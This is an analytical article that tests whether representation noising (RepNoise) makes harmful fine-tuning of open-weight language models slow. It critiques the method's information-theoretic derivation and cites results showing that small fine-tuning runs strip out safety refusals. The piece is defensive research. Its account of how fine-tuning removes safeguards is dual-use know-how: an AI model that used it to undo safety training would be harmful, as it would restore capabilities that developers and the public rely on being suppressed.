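# Does removing information from a model's representations make harmful tasks slow to relearn?

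## The claim and the terms it rests on

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Developers usually teach such models to refuse harmful requests before release, but further training on harmful examples, called harmful fine-tuning, can remove the refusals or add new harmful skills. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called representation noising, or RepNoise, in which developers train a model before release until its internal activations on harmful text look like random noise.

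The method rests on the claim that if a model's activations on harmful text carry little information at every layer, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn) needs many updates to recover the harmful behaviour. The condition describes the model as the developer releases it, but the conclusion is about what happens when someone else later changes the weights. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a paper with the same lead author, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed that low mutual information at release cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

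### Why removal looked like the answer

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once the weights are public, users can switch the filters off and nobody can recall the copies. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Adversarial fine-tuning typically undoes ordinary safety training and "unlearning" (training meant to delete a capability) within dozens of steps, and the best defences that outside testers have checked last several hundred.

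The attack needs little data. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained chat model from Meta, on 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, its average score from a harmfulness classifier rose from 0.05 to 0.47. With 10,000 pairs, the score reached 0.74. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that common, harmless datasets also weaken safety training, though less than harmful ones do, so users can cause the damage without intending to. Newer methods have the same weakness. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning on 400 conversations undid safety behaviour that the experimenters had just trained into the model, even when all 400 were benign.

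By 2024 the favoured explanation for why so much safety training could be undone so quickly was that it suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested this on small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance, such as counting how often one letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count a different letter. The models mostly kept the old ability and learned a thin "wrapper" over it. Pruning a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more gradient steps, could be enough to bring the old behaviour back.

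Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in GPT2-medium, a small language model. They trained it on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations until its average toxicity on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weight vectors that promote toxic words barely changed. Many small changes across the layers added up to an offset in the activations, which kept them out of the regions that trigger those vectors.

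This evidence comes from synthetic tasks and one small model, so it supports the suppression view but doesn't prove it for large systems. Later work has mostly agreed with it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes deleting the weights responsible for harmful generation in three models. Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples then partly restored harmful generation, which the paper attributes to knowledge that the deletion had not erased. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes safety fine-tuning as often a suppressive wrapper.

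RepNoise proposes that if models relearn quickly because the harmful capability is still inside them, removing it should make them relearn slowly. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the experiments above. They show that a leftover capability makes relearning fast, but they do not rule out other causes.

### Entropy, mutual information and representations

To say that a capability has been "taken out" one needs a measure of what was there. RepNoise borrows its measure from information theory.

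Entropy is the uncertainty about a random variable before anyone observes it. For a variable Z with discrete values, H(Z) = E[−log p(Z)], the average of the negative logarithm of each value's probability. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

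I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X by as much, on average, as knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Z are independent.

A representation, written Z, is the set of activations that a network computes from an input at a given layer. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights and applies a fixed non-linear function, so a model has one representation of a text per layer. The weights determine the representations but are not themselves representations, and Rosati and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two. The distinction matters for the claim because the defender measures information in activations while the attacker changes weights. Any argument that low information makes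 relearning slow therefore has to connect the information in the activations to how the weights change.

### The input, the harmful answer and the model's output

Three further variables are easy to confuse. X is the input, which consists of a harmful prompt and any part of the answer that comes before the word being predicted. Y is the harmful answer that the attacker's dataset gives as the target. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction. The attacker's data determine how Y depends on X, so changing the model's weights cannot alter that relationship. But the network computes Ŷ from Z, so Ŷ changes whenever the relevant weights do.

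The four variables form a chain, Y – X – Z – Ŷ. The network sees only X, so whatever Z reveals about Y it reveals by way of X, and Ŷ depends on the prompt only by way of Z. The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a variable cannot add information about its source. More exactly, if A and C are connected only through B, then I(A;C) can exceed neither I(A;B) nor I(B;C). Applied to this chain, it gives three limits:

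- I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z): the activations cannot tell more about the harmful answer than they tell about the prompt.
- I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z): the model's output cannot depend on the prompt more than the activations do.
- I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Z;Y): the output cannot track the harmful answer better than the activations do.

The RepNoise paper states a similar inequality, I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), but uses Y for both the network's output and the reference text that the output should match. The inequality holds for the output, Ŷ, but not in general for the reference text, which here is the attacker's answers. For example, a network whose activations are the same for every prompt has I(X;Z) = 0, even though the prompts still determine the harmful answers.

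For example, suppose there are four equally likely harmful prompts, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, so H(X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose also that a layer's representation, Z, keeps only the first digit. Someone who sees Z = 0 knows that the prompt was 00 or 01 but not which, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and I(X;Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

How much this layer reveals about the harmful answer depends on what the answer is. If Y is the first digit, Z determines it completely and I(Z;Y) = 1 bit. If Y is the second digit, both answers are equally likely whatever the value of Z, so I(Z;Y) = 0. The layer is the same in both cases, and so is I(X;Z). I(X;Z) is therefore an upper bound on I(Z;Y) but doesn't determine its value.

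| Harmful answer Y | Model's output Ŷ | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | I(Y;Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | The harmful answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| First digit | The same refusal every time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Second digit | Anything computed from Z | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The middle row illustrates the suppression view. The model refuses every prompt, so its output carries no information about the harmful answer, but the answer is still intact in the activations, and an attacker only has to reconnect it to the output. RepNoise is meant to produce the model in the bottom row, whose outputs could be identical to those of the model in the middle row.

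In the example, a defender who lowers I(X;Z) to zero also forces I(Z;Y) to zero. Lowering I(X;Z) from 2 bits to 1 guarantees much less, because the lost bit may be the harmful one or an unrelated one. Rosati and colleagues define removing information as reducing I(Z;Y), and say that a representation has no information about Y when I(Z;Y) is 0. But their method also acts on I(X;Z), so a partial reduction in I(X;Z) needs separate evidence of which information was removed.

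Rosati and colleagues call I(Z;Y) = 0 "complete capability information removal" in the 2026 paper. They give an equivalent condition, which is that no decoder of any kind, given the activations, can predict the harmful answer better than one that ignores them and guesses from how common each answer is. This is a demanding standard, and the failure of one particular decoder shows far less. For example, suppose Y is whether the two digits of the prompt differ, and Z keeps both digits. Then I(Z;Y) is a full bit, but a linear classifier cannot separate the two answers, because it can only add up weighted digits and compare the total with a cut-off.

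### Relearning time and what a defence has to do

Relearning time is the number of training updates before the loss on the harmful task (the model's average prediction error on the attacker's examples) falls to a set threshold. In symbols, for released weights θ, an attack A and a threshold ε,

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which the expected loss after t updates is at most ε.

If the loss never gets that low, τ is infinite. Rosati and colleagues call τ the loss hitting time and define it for a specific attack, which includes the weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the step size and the samples. A model therefore has no single relearning time. For a family of attacks, the relevant time is the shortest. The 2024 paper uses a slightly different criterion, counting an attack as successful once a harmfulness measure passes a limit the defender has chosen. A model may meet the two criteria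 at different steps.

The number of updates is also only a proxy for the time and money an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a tenfold increase in relearning time can be a real scientific result and still be a small obstacle to an attacker who already has the data.

The RepNoise paper takes its four criteria for a successful defence from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by the same lead author. Resistance means that harmful fine-tuning takes as many updates as possible to push the model past the defender's limit. Stability means that the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalization means that a defence built from one set of harmful examples holds against attacks that use examples the defender never saw. Trainability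 means that other people can still fine-tune the defended model on harmless data about as quickly and as well as the original.

The last condition is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune for any purpose is still protected from attackers. Part of the argument for including it is that people with harmless uses in mind would otherwise have a reason to break the defence and share the result.

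The claim about information is meant to explain resistance, which *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* divides into two forms. In the strong form, the model never crosses the limit however long the attacker trains, while in the weak form, crossing it takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. RepNoise is designed to provide the weak form, so its goal is to make relearning slow, not impossible. The threat model assumes an attacker who cannot pay to train a comparable model from scratch, because one who can has no need of the released weights.

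Recent defences also aim only to slow relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method, BECON, slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and that stronger resistance somewhat reduces general performance. A delay measured against one attack may not hold against another. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the attacker's harmful data, method of adaptation or starting weights, one at a time. In many cases the defended model then relearned nearly as well as an undefended one. Most of their tests used image generators and image classifiers, but some used language models.

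## The derivation from mutual information to slow relearning

To connect low information at release with slow relearning afterwards, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, use a formula for the probability that training carries a model from one set of weights to another. In outline, their argument is:

low I(X;Z) → low I(Z;Y) → high loss on harmful text → large gradients → low probability of reaching harmful weights → slow relearning

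The gradient ∇L points in the direction of weight change that raises the loss L fastest, and its length measures how steep the loss is at the current weights. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction. The middle steps of the derivation are the weak ones, and a reader can check them with a calculator.

### The probability of getting from one task to another

Achille, Mbeng and Soatto derived the formula in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) to explain why fine-tuning a trained network on a new task only sometimes works. A network trained on one task can be hard to fine-tune on another, even when the two tasks are similar by most measures. A companion paper, *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019), also examines this problem.

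In practice, networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The estimate is the true gradient plus some noise. Achille and colleagues treat the weights θ as a particle that rolls downhill while random kicks push it about:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) + √(2D) · n(t)

Here n(t) is random noise and D sets its strength, which grows with the step size and shrinks with the batch size. (Their loss also includes a penalty on large weights, which doesn't affect the argument.) Because of the noise, many paths lead from the starting weights θ₀ to the final weights θ*. Each path has a weight:

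exp(−∫ [ ‖dθ/dt + ∇L‖² / 4D − ½∇²L ] dt)

The squared term penalizes any mismatch between the weights' motion and the gradient. It is zero when the weights move at exactly the speed and in the direction set by the gradient, and it grows as they depart from that. The divergence term, which contains ∇²L, adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction.

Summing over all paths that arrive in the time allowed gives the transition probability. Multiplying out the square splits it in two, because ∇L · dθ/dt is just the rate at which the loss changes, and its total along any path is L(θ*) − L(θ₀):

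- The static factor, exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)] / 2D), depends only on the loss at the two ends.
- The reachability factor is the sum over paths of exp(−(1/2D) ∫ [ ½‖dθ/dt‖² + ½‖∇L‖² − D∇²L ] dt). It measures whether likely paths connect the two ends.

The theory has some experimental support. When Achille and colleagues replaced more of the labels in an image dataset with random ones, a network took longer to fit the dataset, and the increase followed the predicted trend. They also found that the time to fine-tune from one image task to another tracked their measure of the distance between the tasks. Going from a complex task to a related simple one was generally easier than the reverse.

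They do connect training time to information, but to information in the weights. Their measure of a task's complexity combines the loss with the amount of information the weights must store, and the expected training time grows with the difference in complexity between two tasks. RepNoise is about information in activations, so its derivation could reuse the formula for the transition probability but needed a new argument to bring in I(X;Z).

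### Theorem 1 and its proof

Rosati and colleagues begin by simplifying the formula. They drop the constant D, set the noise to zero and set the divergence term to zero, which leaves

p(θ₀ → θ*) ≈ exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) × (sum over paths of exp(−∫ ∇L dt))

The inner exponent has a plus sign in one version of the paper and a minus sign in another, and only the minus sign fits the argument. The exponent must be a number, but the gradient is a vector, so ∇L presumably stands for the gradient's magnitude, which the accompanying text discusses.

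The 2024 paper calls its treatment of the noise and the divergence two strong assumptions, and says that the divergence might play a major role. According to the paper, a large negative divergence along the path to the harmful weights could make them much easier to reach than the simplified formula suggests, and a large positive one could make them much harder to reach. Including the divergence would require the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss, and the paper leaves this to future work.

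Setting the noise to zero causes another difficulty. Gradient descent from given weights then follows a single path, which either reaches θ* or doesn't, so there are no other paths to sum over and the probability can only be 0 or 1. The simplified formula is best read as a heuristic for what makes relearning hard, not as an approximation with a known error.

Theorem 1 concerns a dataset, which for this purpose is the attacker's harmful text, and final weights θ* that minimize the loss on it. It states that the starting weights with the lowest transition probability to θ* are the ones that minimize I(X;Z), the mutual information between the inputs and the activations. The proof has four steps:

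1. The size of the gradients determines the reachability factor, and larger gradients mean a harder path.
2. By a theorem from another paper, when the cross-entropy loss (the ordinary loss for predicting the next word) rises, I(Z;Y) falls, and vice versa.
3. A higher loss means larger gradients, so lowering I(Z;Y) makes the path harder. It also raises the loss at the starting weights, which the proof takes to reduce the static factor.
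4. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) can't exceed I(X;Z), so minimizing I(X;Z) minimizes I(Z;Y) as well.

In their NeurIPS 2024 slides, Rosati and colleagues added that RepNoise doesn't minimize the transition probability optimally, that training dynamics are still very poorly understood, and that the method needs empirical validation.

### The loss and the training procedure

Theorem 1 recommends lowering I(X;Z) on harmful text, and RepNoise tries to do this with a loss made of three parts. The retention loss is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless answers, and it keeps the model useful. The noise term pulls activations on harmful answers towards Gaussian noise. The ascent term rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly. Together they are

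total loss = retention loss + a × (noise term) − b × log(harmful loss)

where a and b set the strength of each part. The training data come in pairs: the same harmful question with a harmful answer and with a safe one, usually a refusal. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of pairs and mark the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the two members of a pair share, which are mainly the question. The noise and ascent terms skip these tokens.
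2. Compute the retention loss on the safe answers.
3. Run the model on the harmful answers and record activations at every layer. Each layer of a transformer ends with a small feed-forward network, the MLP, whose output the model adds to a running total called the residual stream. RepNoise takes the MLP's output before this addition.
4. At each layer, draw samples of Gaussian noise and measure how far the activations are from them.
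5. At each layer, feed the activations to the model's own output head, the part that turns activations into word probabilities, and compute the loss on the harmful answer.
6. Average the last two quantities over the layers, combine them with the retention loss and update the weights.

The derivation calls for a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but the code replaces it with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only samples. Let k(u,v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²), which is near 1 for two points close together and near 0 for two far apart. If z and z′ are activations and g and g′ are noise samples, then

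MMD = E[k(z,z′)] + E[k(g,g′)] − 2E[k(z,g)]

When the activations and the noise have the same distribution, an activation and a noise sample are as close on average as two activations or two noise samples, so the total is zero. RepNoise uses a version that combines several such kernels.

The ascent term uses a logarithm because the harmful loss can grow large enough to dominate everything else. Taking the logarithm divides the ascent gradient by the current loss, so the push towards worse predictions is doubled at a harmful loss of 0.5 and cut to a tenth at a loss of 10.

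For the main question-answering experiments, the paper gives the strengths as α = 1 and β = 0.001, but it is inconsistent about which term each one multiplies. The equation in the main text attaches α to the noise term and β to the ascent term, while the algorithm listing does the reverse. The coefficient on the noise term could therefore be a thousand times that on the ascent term or a thousandth of it, so it is hard to tell from the settings alone which term has the larger effect.

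Two details of the procedure also weaken its connection to the theorem. The theorem assumes that all the information the output contains about the prompt passes through Z. But besides the MLP outputs, a transformer's residual stream carries the original word embeddings and the results of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Even if every MLP output on the harmful answer were pure noise, information about the prompt could still reach the output.

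Similarly, because the procedure skips the shared tokens, it doesn't minimize I(X;Z) for the whole harmful text. Activations on the question receive no direct push towards noise, and attention carries information from them to the answer tokens. Skipping these tokens makes practical sense, since a model has to recognize a harmful question to refuse it.

### A higher starting loss raises the static factor

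In the proof, lower information means a higher starting loss, and a higher starting loss is supposed to reduce the static factor. The formula gives the opposite result. Suppose that the attack ends at a loss of 0.5. If the released model starts at a loss of 1, the static factor is

exp(−[0.5 − 1]) = exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65

If the defence raises the starting loss to 5, the factor becomes

exp(−[0.5 − 5]) = exp(4.5) ≈ 90

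The defence has made this factor about 55 times larger. The sign is the same in the original paper, so it is not a copying error. Achille and colleagues treat a large drop in loss as something that favours the transition, although a lack of likely paths can still prevent it. This matches the picture of a particle that moves more readily downhill than uphill.

Restoring the constant D doesn't help. Rosati and colleagues say they left it out because estimating it properly would only make the transition probability smaller. But D is in the denominator, and it is small when the step size is small. With 2D = 0.1, the two static factors become exp(5) ≈ 148 and exp(45) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹, so both are larger than before and much further apart.

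The intuition is partly right, because a model that starts with a higher loss has further to go. Suppose each update removes 1% of the remaining loss. Getting from 1 to 0.5 then takes 69 updates, and getting from 5 to 0.5 takes 230. A higher starting loss can therefore delay relearning, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the loss, so each tenfold increase adds about 229 updates. These figures assume the rate stays at 1%, but a defence that raises the starting loss may also raise or lower that rate.

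### Larger gradients usually mean faster descent

Taken alone, the reachability factor supports the proof. Its exponent contains −‖∇L‖², so the factor shrinks as gradients grow. But the static and reachability factors come from splitting a single square, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

Consider a path that follows the gradient exactly, so that dθ/dt = −∇L. Along it, ½‖dθ/dt‖² + ½‖∇L‖² is simply ‖∇L‖². The loss changes at the rate

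dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖²

so the total of ‖∇L‖² along the path equals the drop in loss. Leaving the divergence term aside and taking 2D = 1, a drop from 5 to 0.5 gives a static factor of exp(4.5) ≈ 90 and multiplies the path's reachability by exp(−4.5) ≈ 1/90. Their product is 1, and it would also be 1 for a drop from 1 to 0.5. The steepness of the path has no net effect on its weight. All that remains is the divergence term, which the RepNoise derivation sets to zero.

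The equation for dL/dt also links the gradient's length to relearning time. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so a gradient twice as long makes it fall four times as fast. For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss is L = ½kθ², starting at 1. With k = 1, the gradient's initial length is 1.41 and the loss reaches 0.5 after 0.35 units of time. With k = 4, the gradient is twice as long at every level of loss, so the loss reaches 0.5 after 0.09 units, a quarter of the time.

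In the 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues prove a result for a loss whose squared gradient is always at least some fixed multiple of the loss still to be removed. If the loss is also smooth and the step size is small enough, each update removes at least a fixed fraction of what remains. Large gradients therefore guarantee a maximum number of relearning steps, but the defender wants to guarantee a minimum.

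Learning can be slow despite large gradients if the gradients are large in some directions and small in others. Take L = ½(100u² + v²), with two weights u and v. A step size above 0.02 makes u overshoot zero by more with each update. At a step size of 0.01, u reaches zero in a single update, but v shrinks by only 1% per update and takes 69 updates to halve. The steep direction limits the step size, which makes progress in the flat direction slow. A defence could exploit this, but the delay comes from uneven curvature, not from the overall size of the gradients, and the simplified formula no longer contains any curvature.

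The attacks in the 2024 paper give another reason to doubt that gradient size matters much. They use Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If a defence made every gradient ten times larger, Adam's updates would hardly change.

### A high loss can leave the information intact

The proof connects loss to information with a theorem from *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training image classifiers to work on data the owner has authorized and fail on other data. The theorem states that if the classes are balanced and the loss between the predicted and true labels rises, then I(Z;Y) falls. (The RepNoise paper calls it Theorem 2, but it is Theorem 1 in the original.) The RepNoise version omits the balanced-classes condition, which next-word prediction doesn't meet because some words are far more common than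 others.

The theorem has a bigger problem, which appears even when the classes are balanced. Let Y be a fair coin toss, so H(Y) is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Let the representation be a perfect copy of the answer, Z = Y. Then I(Z;Y) is 1 bit for any output head. The table shows four possible heads, and its last column gives the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's two logits.

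| Probability on the correct label | Loss (nats) | I(Z;Y) | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 bit | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 bit | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1 bit | 1.41 |

The head in the third row gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99, so its loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats, more than 450 times the loss in the first row. But Z hasn't changed, and reversing the head's prediction recovers the answer. Suppose the head has one weight, w, and gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). In the third row w is about −4.6, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 brings the loss below that of a coin toss in six updates.

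The theorem goes wrong in its proof. Wang and colleagues assume that Z, the predicted label Ŷ and the true label Y form a chain, Z → Ŷ → Y. The data processing inequality then gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Ŷ;Y). They argue that as the loss rises, the predicted label matches the true label less often, so I(Ŷ;Y) falls.

The last step fails once predictions are worse than chance. For two balanced labels, if the prediction is right a fraction q of the time whichever label is true, then

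I(Ŷ;Y) = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

This is 0.92 bits when q = 0.99, falls to 0 when q = 0.5, and returns to 0.92 bits when q = 0.01. A predictor that is almost always wrong is as informative as one that is almost always right. The argument works as accuracy falls from perfect to chance, but nothing in gradient ascent makes it stop at chance. The need for a logarithm to keep the harmful loss under control suggests that gradient ascent often goes well past chance in practice.

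When there are many labels, the output of a model that is always wrong can contain almost no information about the correct label. If there are 1,000 equally likely labels and the wrong predictions are spread evenly over the other 999, I(Ŷ;Y) is only about 0.0014 bits. The activations Z can still contain more, because in the correct chain, Y – X – Z – Ŷ, the information in the output is a lower limit on the information in the activations. Wang and colleagues' chain makes it an upper limit, which amounts to assuming that the head never discards anything useful about the label.

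Wang and colleagues warn that raising the loss might change only the classifier at the top of the network and have little effect on the layers that produce the representation. Someone could then easily restore performance by fine-tuning on a few labelled examples. To prevent this, they added a second term, also based on MMD, that pushes the representations of authorized and unauthorized data apart.

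Rosati and colleagues give a related reason for adding the noise term, and in their experiments gradient ascent alone failed against the stronger attacks. Applying the ascent term at every layer doesn't solve the problem, because the loss at each layer is computed with the same output head. A high loss at a given layer shows that this head can't decode the harmful answer there, but another decoder might.

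The table also tests the step from high loss to large gradients. Between the third and fourth rows, the loss doubles but the gradient grows by only 1%. With two labels, the gradient's length can't exceed √2, about 1.41, however high the loss goes. The gradient with respect to the weights is this gradient multiplied by the parameter Jacobian, the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The Jacobian can be large or small at any level of loss, so a high loss doesn't determine how large the weight gradients are.

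Theorem 1 in fact needs the "vice versa" in step 2, because it starts from low information and has to arrive at a high loss. Here a weaker statement does hold. The 2026 paper uses the identity

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − (lowest loss that any decoder of Z can achieve)

The model's own head can't achieve a lower loss than the best decoder, so its loss is at least H(Y) − I(Z;Y). In the coin example, if I(Z;Y) is zero, this minimum is 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing. The wrong head has a much higher loss, 4.6 nats, even though its representation holds the complete answer.

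Each bit of information left in Z lowers the guaranteed minimum loss by one bit. Even when none is left, the inequality sets a minimum only for the loss before the attack begins, and it doesn't limit how much the first update can reduce that loss.

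## Whether a representation can lose information that the input still carries

The derivation assumes that a defender can lower the mutual information between harmful prompts and the activations they produce. But the attacker still has the prompts and feeds them to the network again at every training step. This raises two problems for RepNoise. Low mutual information when the model is released may not matter while the input is still available, and the defender's training may not be able to lower it at all.

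### Information bottleneck theory

Rosati and colleagues take their picture of a network from information bottleneck theory, which Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied to neural networks in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. An input such as a photograph has far more entropy than its label, so most of what a network receives has no bearing on the answer. A good representation keeps the part that predicts the answer and drops the rest. The theory expresses this with two conditions:

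- A representation is sufficient if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so that it tells as much about the answer as the input does.
- A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X;Z).

A representation that meets both conditions exactly may not exist, so the theory settles for a trade-off and minimizes

I(X;Z) − λ · I(Z;Y)

where λ sets the value of a bit about the answer. Take the four equally likely prompts used earlier, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and let Y be the first digit. With λ = 3, a representation that keeps both digits scores 2 − 3 = −1, one that keeps only the first digit scores 1 − 3 = −2, and a constant scores 0. The first digit alone has the lowest score, and it is also the minimal sufficient representation. With λ = 0.5 the constant wins, because a bit about the answer is then worth less than it costs to keep.

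Since each layer sees only the output of the layer before it, the data processing inequality gives a chain for a network with layers Z₁, Z₂ and so on:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z₁;Y) ≥ I(Z₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

The theory is attractive to a defender because if the activations at one layer contain no information about the harmful answer, no later layer can recover it, as long as the weights don't change.

In RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues want the representation to stay sufficient on harmless text, but on harmful text they want to lower I(Z;Y) until it is no longer sufficient. This amounts to changing the minus sign in the formula above to a plus, so that training reduces the representation's information about both the prompt and the answer. The ideal representation of harmful text would then be a constant.

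Their appendix writes the sufficiency condition as I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z), which differs from the usual one. In the four-prompt example, a representation that keeps both digits has I(Z;Y) = 1 bit and I(X;Z) = 2 bits. It fails their condition because it contains something irrelevant as well as everything about the answer. A constant contains nothing about the answer but meets the condition, because both sides are zero. Meeting or failing the condition therefore doesn't show whether harmful information has been removed; only a fall in I(Z;Y) would show that.

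### The prompt still determines the harmful answer

The mutual information I(X;Y) between prompts and harmful answers depends only on the attacker's dataset, so changing the model's weights cannot lower it. In the example, it is 1 bit before the defence, after the defence and after the attack.

The RepNoise paper uses Y for both the prediction and the true answer, but its inequality I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), where X is the prompt and Z is the representation, holds only for the prediction. If it also held for the true answer, the defence would be impossible, because I(X;Z) could never fall below the fixed value of I(X;Y). The inequality comes from a chain in which the answer depends on the prompt only through the representation. Tishby and Zaslavsky had already pointed out that this chain is incorrect for general distributions, and used separate symbols for the true answer and the prediction.

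The slip matters in the proof of Theorem 1, which goes from minimizing I(X;Z) to minimizing I(X;Y), and from there to minimizing I(Z;Y). When Y is the true answers, I(X;Y) is a constant, so the middle step has nothing to minimize. The proof can skip that step, because I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) follows directly from the correct chain, Y – X – Z.

But the correct chain also gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the limit that matters during an attack, and the defence does not lower it. Once the attacker changes the weights, I(X;Z) can rise again, and the activations can come to contain anything about the answer that the prompt contains. It is therefore a little misleading to say that fine-tuning "recovers" removed information, because the prompts and answers in the attacker's dataset supply all the information that I(X;Y) measures. The attacker only has to change the weights so that the activations carry it.

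A model's weights also store knowledge, such as facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the attacker's examples, and removing those facts could deprive an attacker of information. I(X;Z) measures how the activations vary with the prompt, so it does not measure this stored knowledge.

### What a claim about speed has to prove

Rosati and colleagues can accept all of this, because they claim only that relearning is slow. The prompt is still available, but the layers must relearn how to turn it into the harmful answer, which takes training updates. Ordinary training gives this reply some support, since a network with random weights has access to every prompt from the start and still takes a long time to train.

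The reply does change what needs to be proved. In the 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues write that a guarantee would have to be a lower bound on relearning time, computed from the measured information, that holds for every released model in some class and every attack in some family. A lower bound of one update is useless, because any model that starts above the threshold needs at least one.

If the loss starts at L₀ and no update can lower it by more than δ, reaching the threshold ε takes at least (L₀ − ε)/δ updates. Suppose the harmful answer is a fair coin toss and I(Z;Y) is zero, so L₀ is at least 0.69 nats, and the threshold is 0.1. Relearning then takes at least 590 updates if δ is 0.001, but the bound falls to one update if δ is 0.6. Low information guarantees a high starting loss, but showing that relearning is slow also requires showing that δ is small.

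A limit on δ also has to hold at every point the attacker might pass through, not only at the released model. Rosati and colleagues mention several things such a limit might draw on, including restrictions on the step size and control over how the parameter Jacobian changes during training. A measurement at release provides neither. They add that their results don't show unlearning to be useless, since it may slow an attack in other ways, such as by raising the initial loss.

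### Mutual information in a network that adds no noise

The argument's premise that RepNoise lowers I(X;Z) is also doubtful. A language model with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same activations. The randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from picking words after the model has computed their probabilities. Because the activations are deterministic and there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, I(X;Z) equals H(Z), the entropy of the activations. The defender can lower it only by making different prompts produce exactly the same activations, not just similar ones.

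For example, let X be −1 or +1 with equal probability and let Z = wX. When w = 1, Z determines X, so the mutual information I(X;Z) is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit when w is 0.001 or a billionth, and it drops to zero only when w is exactly zero. I(X;Z) is nearly useless as a training target because it is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show which way to change w.

This problem came up in research on the information bottleneck. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first fit their data and then enter a compression phase, in which I(X;Z) falls. They estimated I(X;Z) by sorting each neuron's activation into 30 bins and computing the information in the binned values. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the result with the original code, on a small network with 4,096 possible inputs. The network's neurons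 used tanh, which flattens out at both ends. When Saxe and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression disappeared.

They traced the cause with a model that has one input, one weight and one hidden neuron. As the weight grows, the binned information first rises because the activations spread over more bins. With tanh, it then falls towards 1 bit because nearly all activations end up in the two extreme bins. With ReLU, it keeps rising. The compression phase thus came largely from the shape of tanh combined with the binning, which is not part of the network. For a continuous input and a network without noise, the true I(X;Z) is generally infinite.

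Saxe and colleagues also found no evident causal link between compression and good performance on new data. In an experiment that bears directly on RepNoise, they gave networks inputs with separate relevant and irrelevant parts. The measured information about the irrelevant part fell during training, even though the total could rise. The total therefore doesn't reliably show how much information remains about any one part, such as the part that predicts harmful answers.

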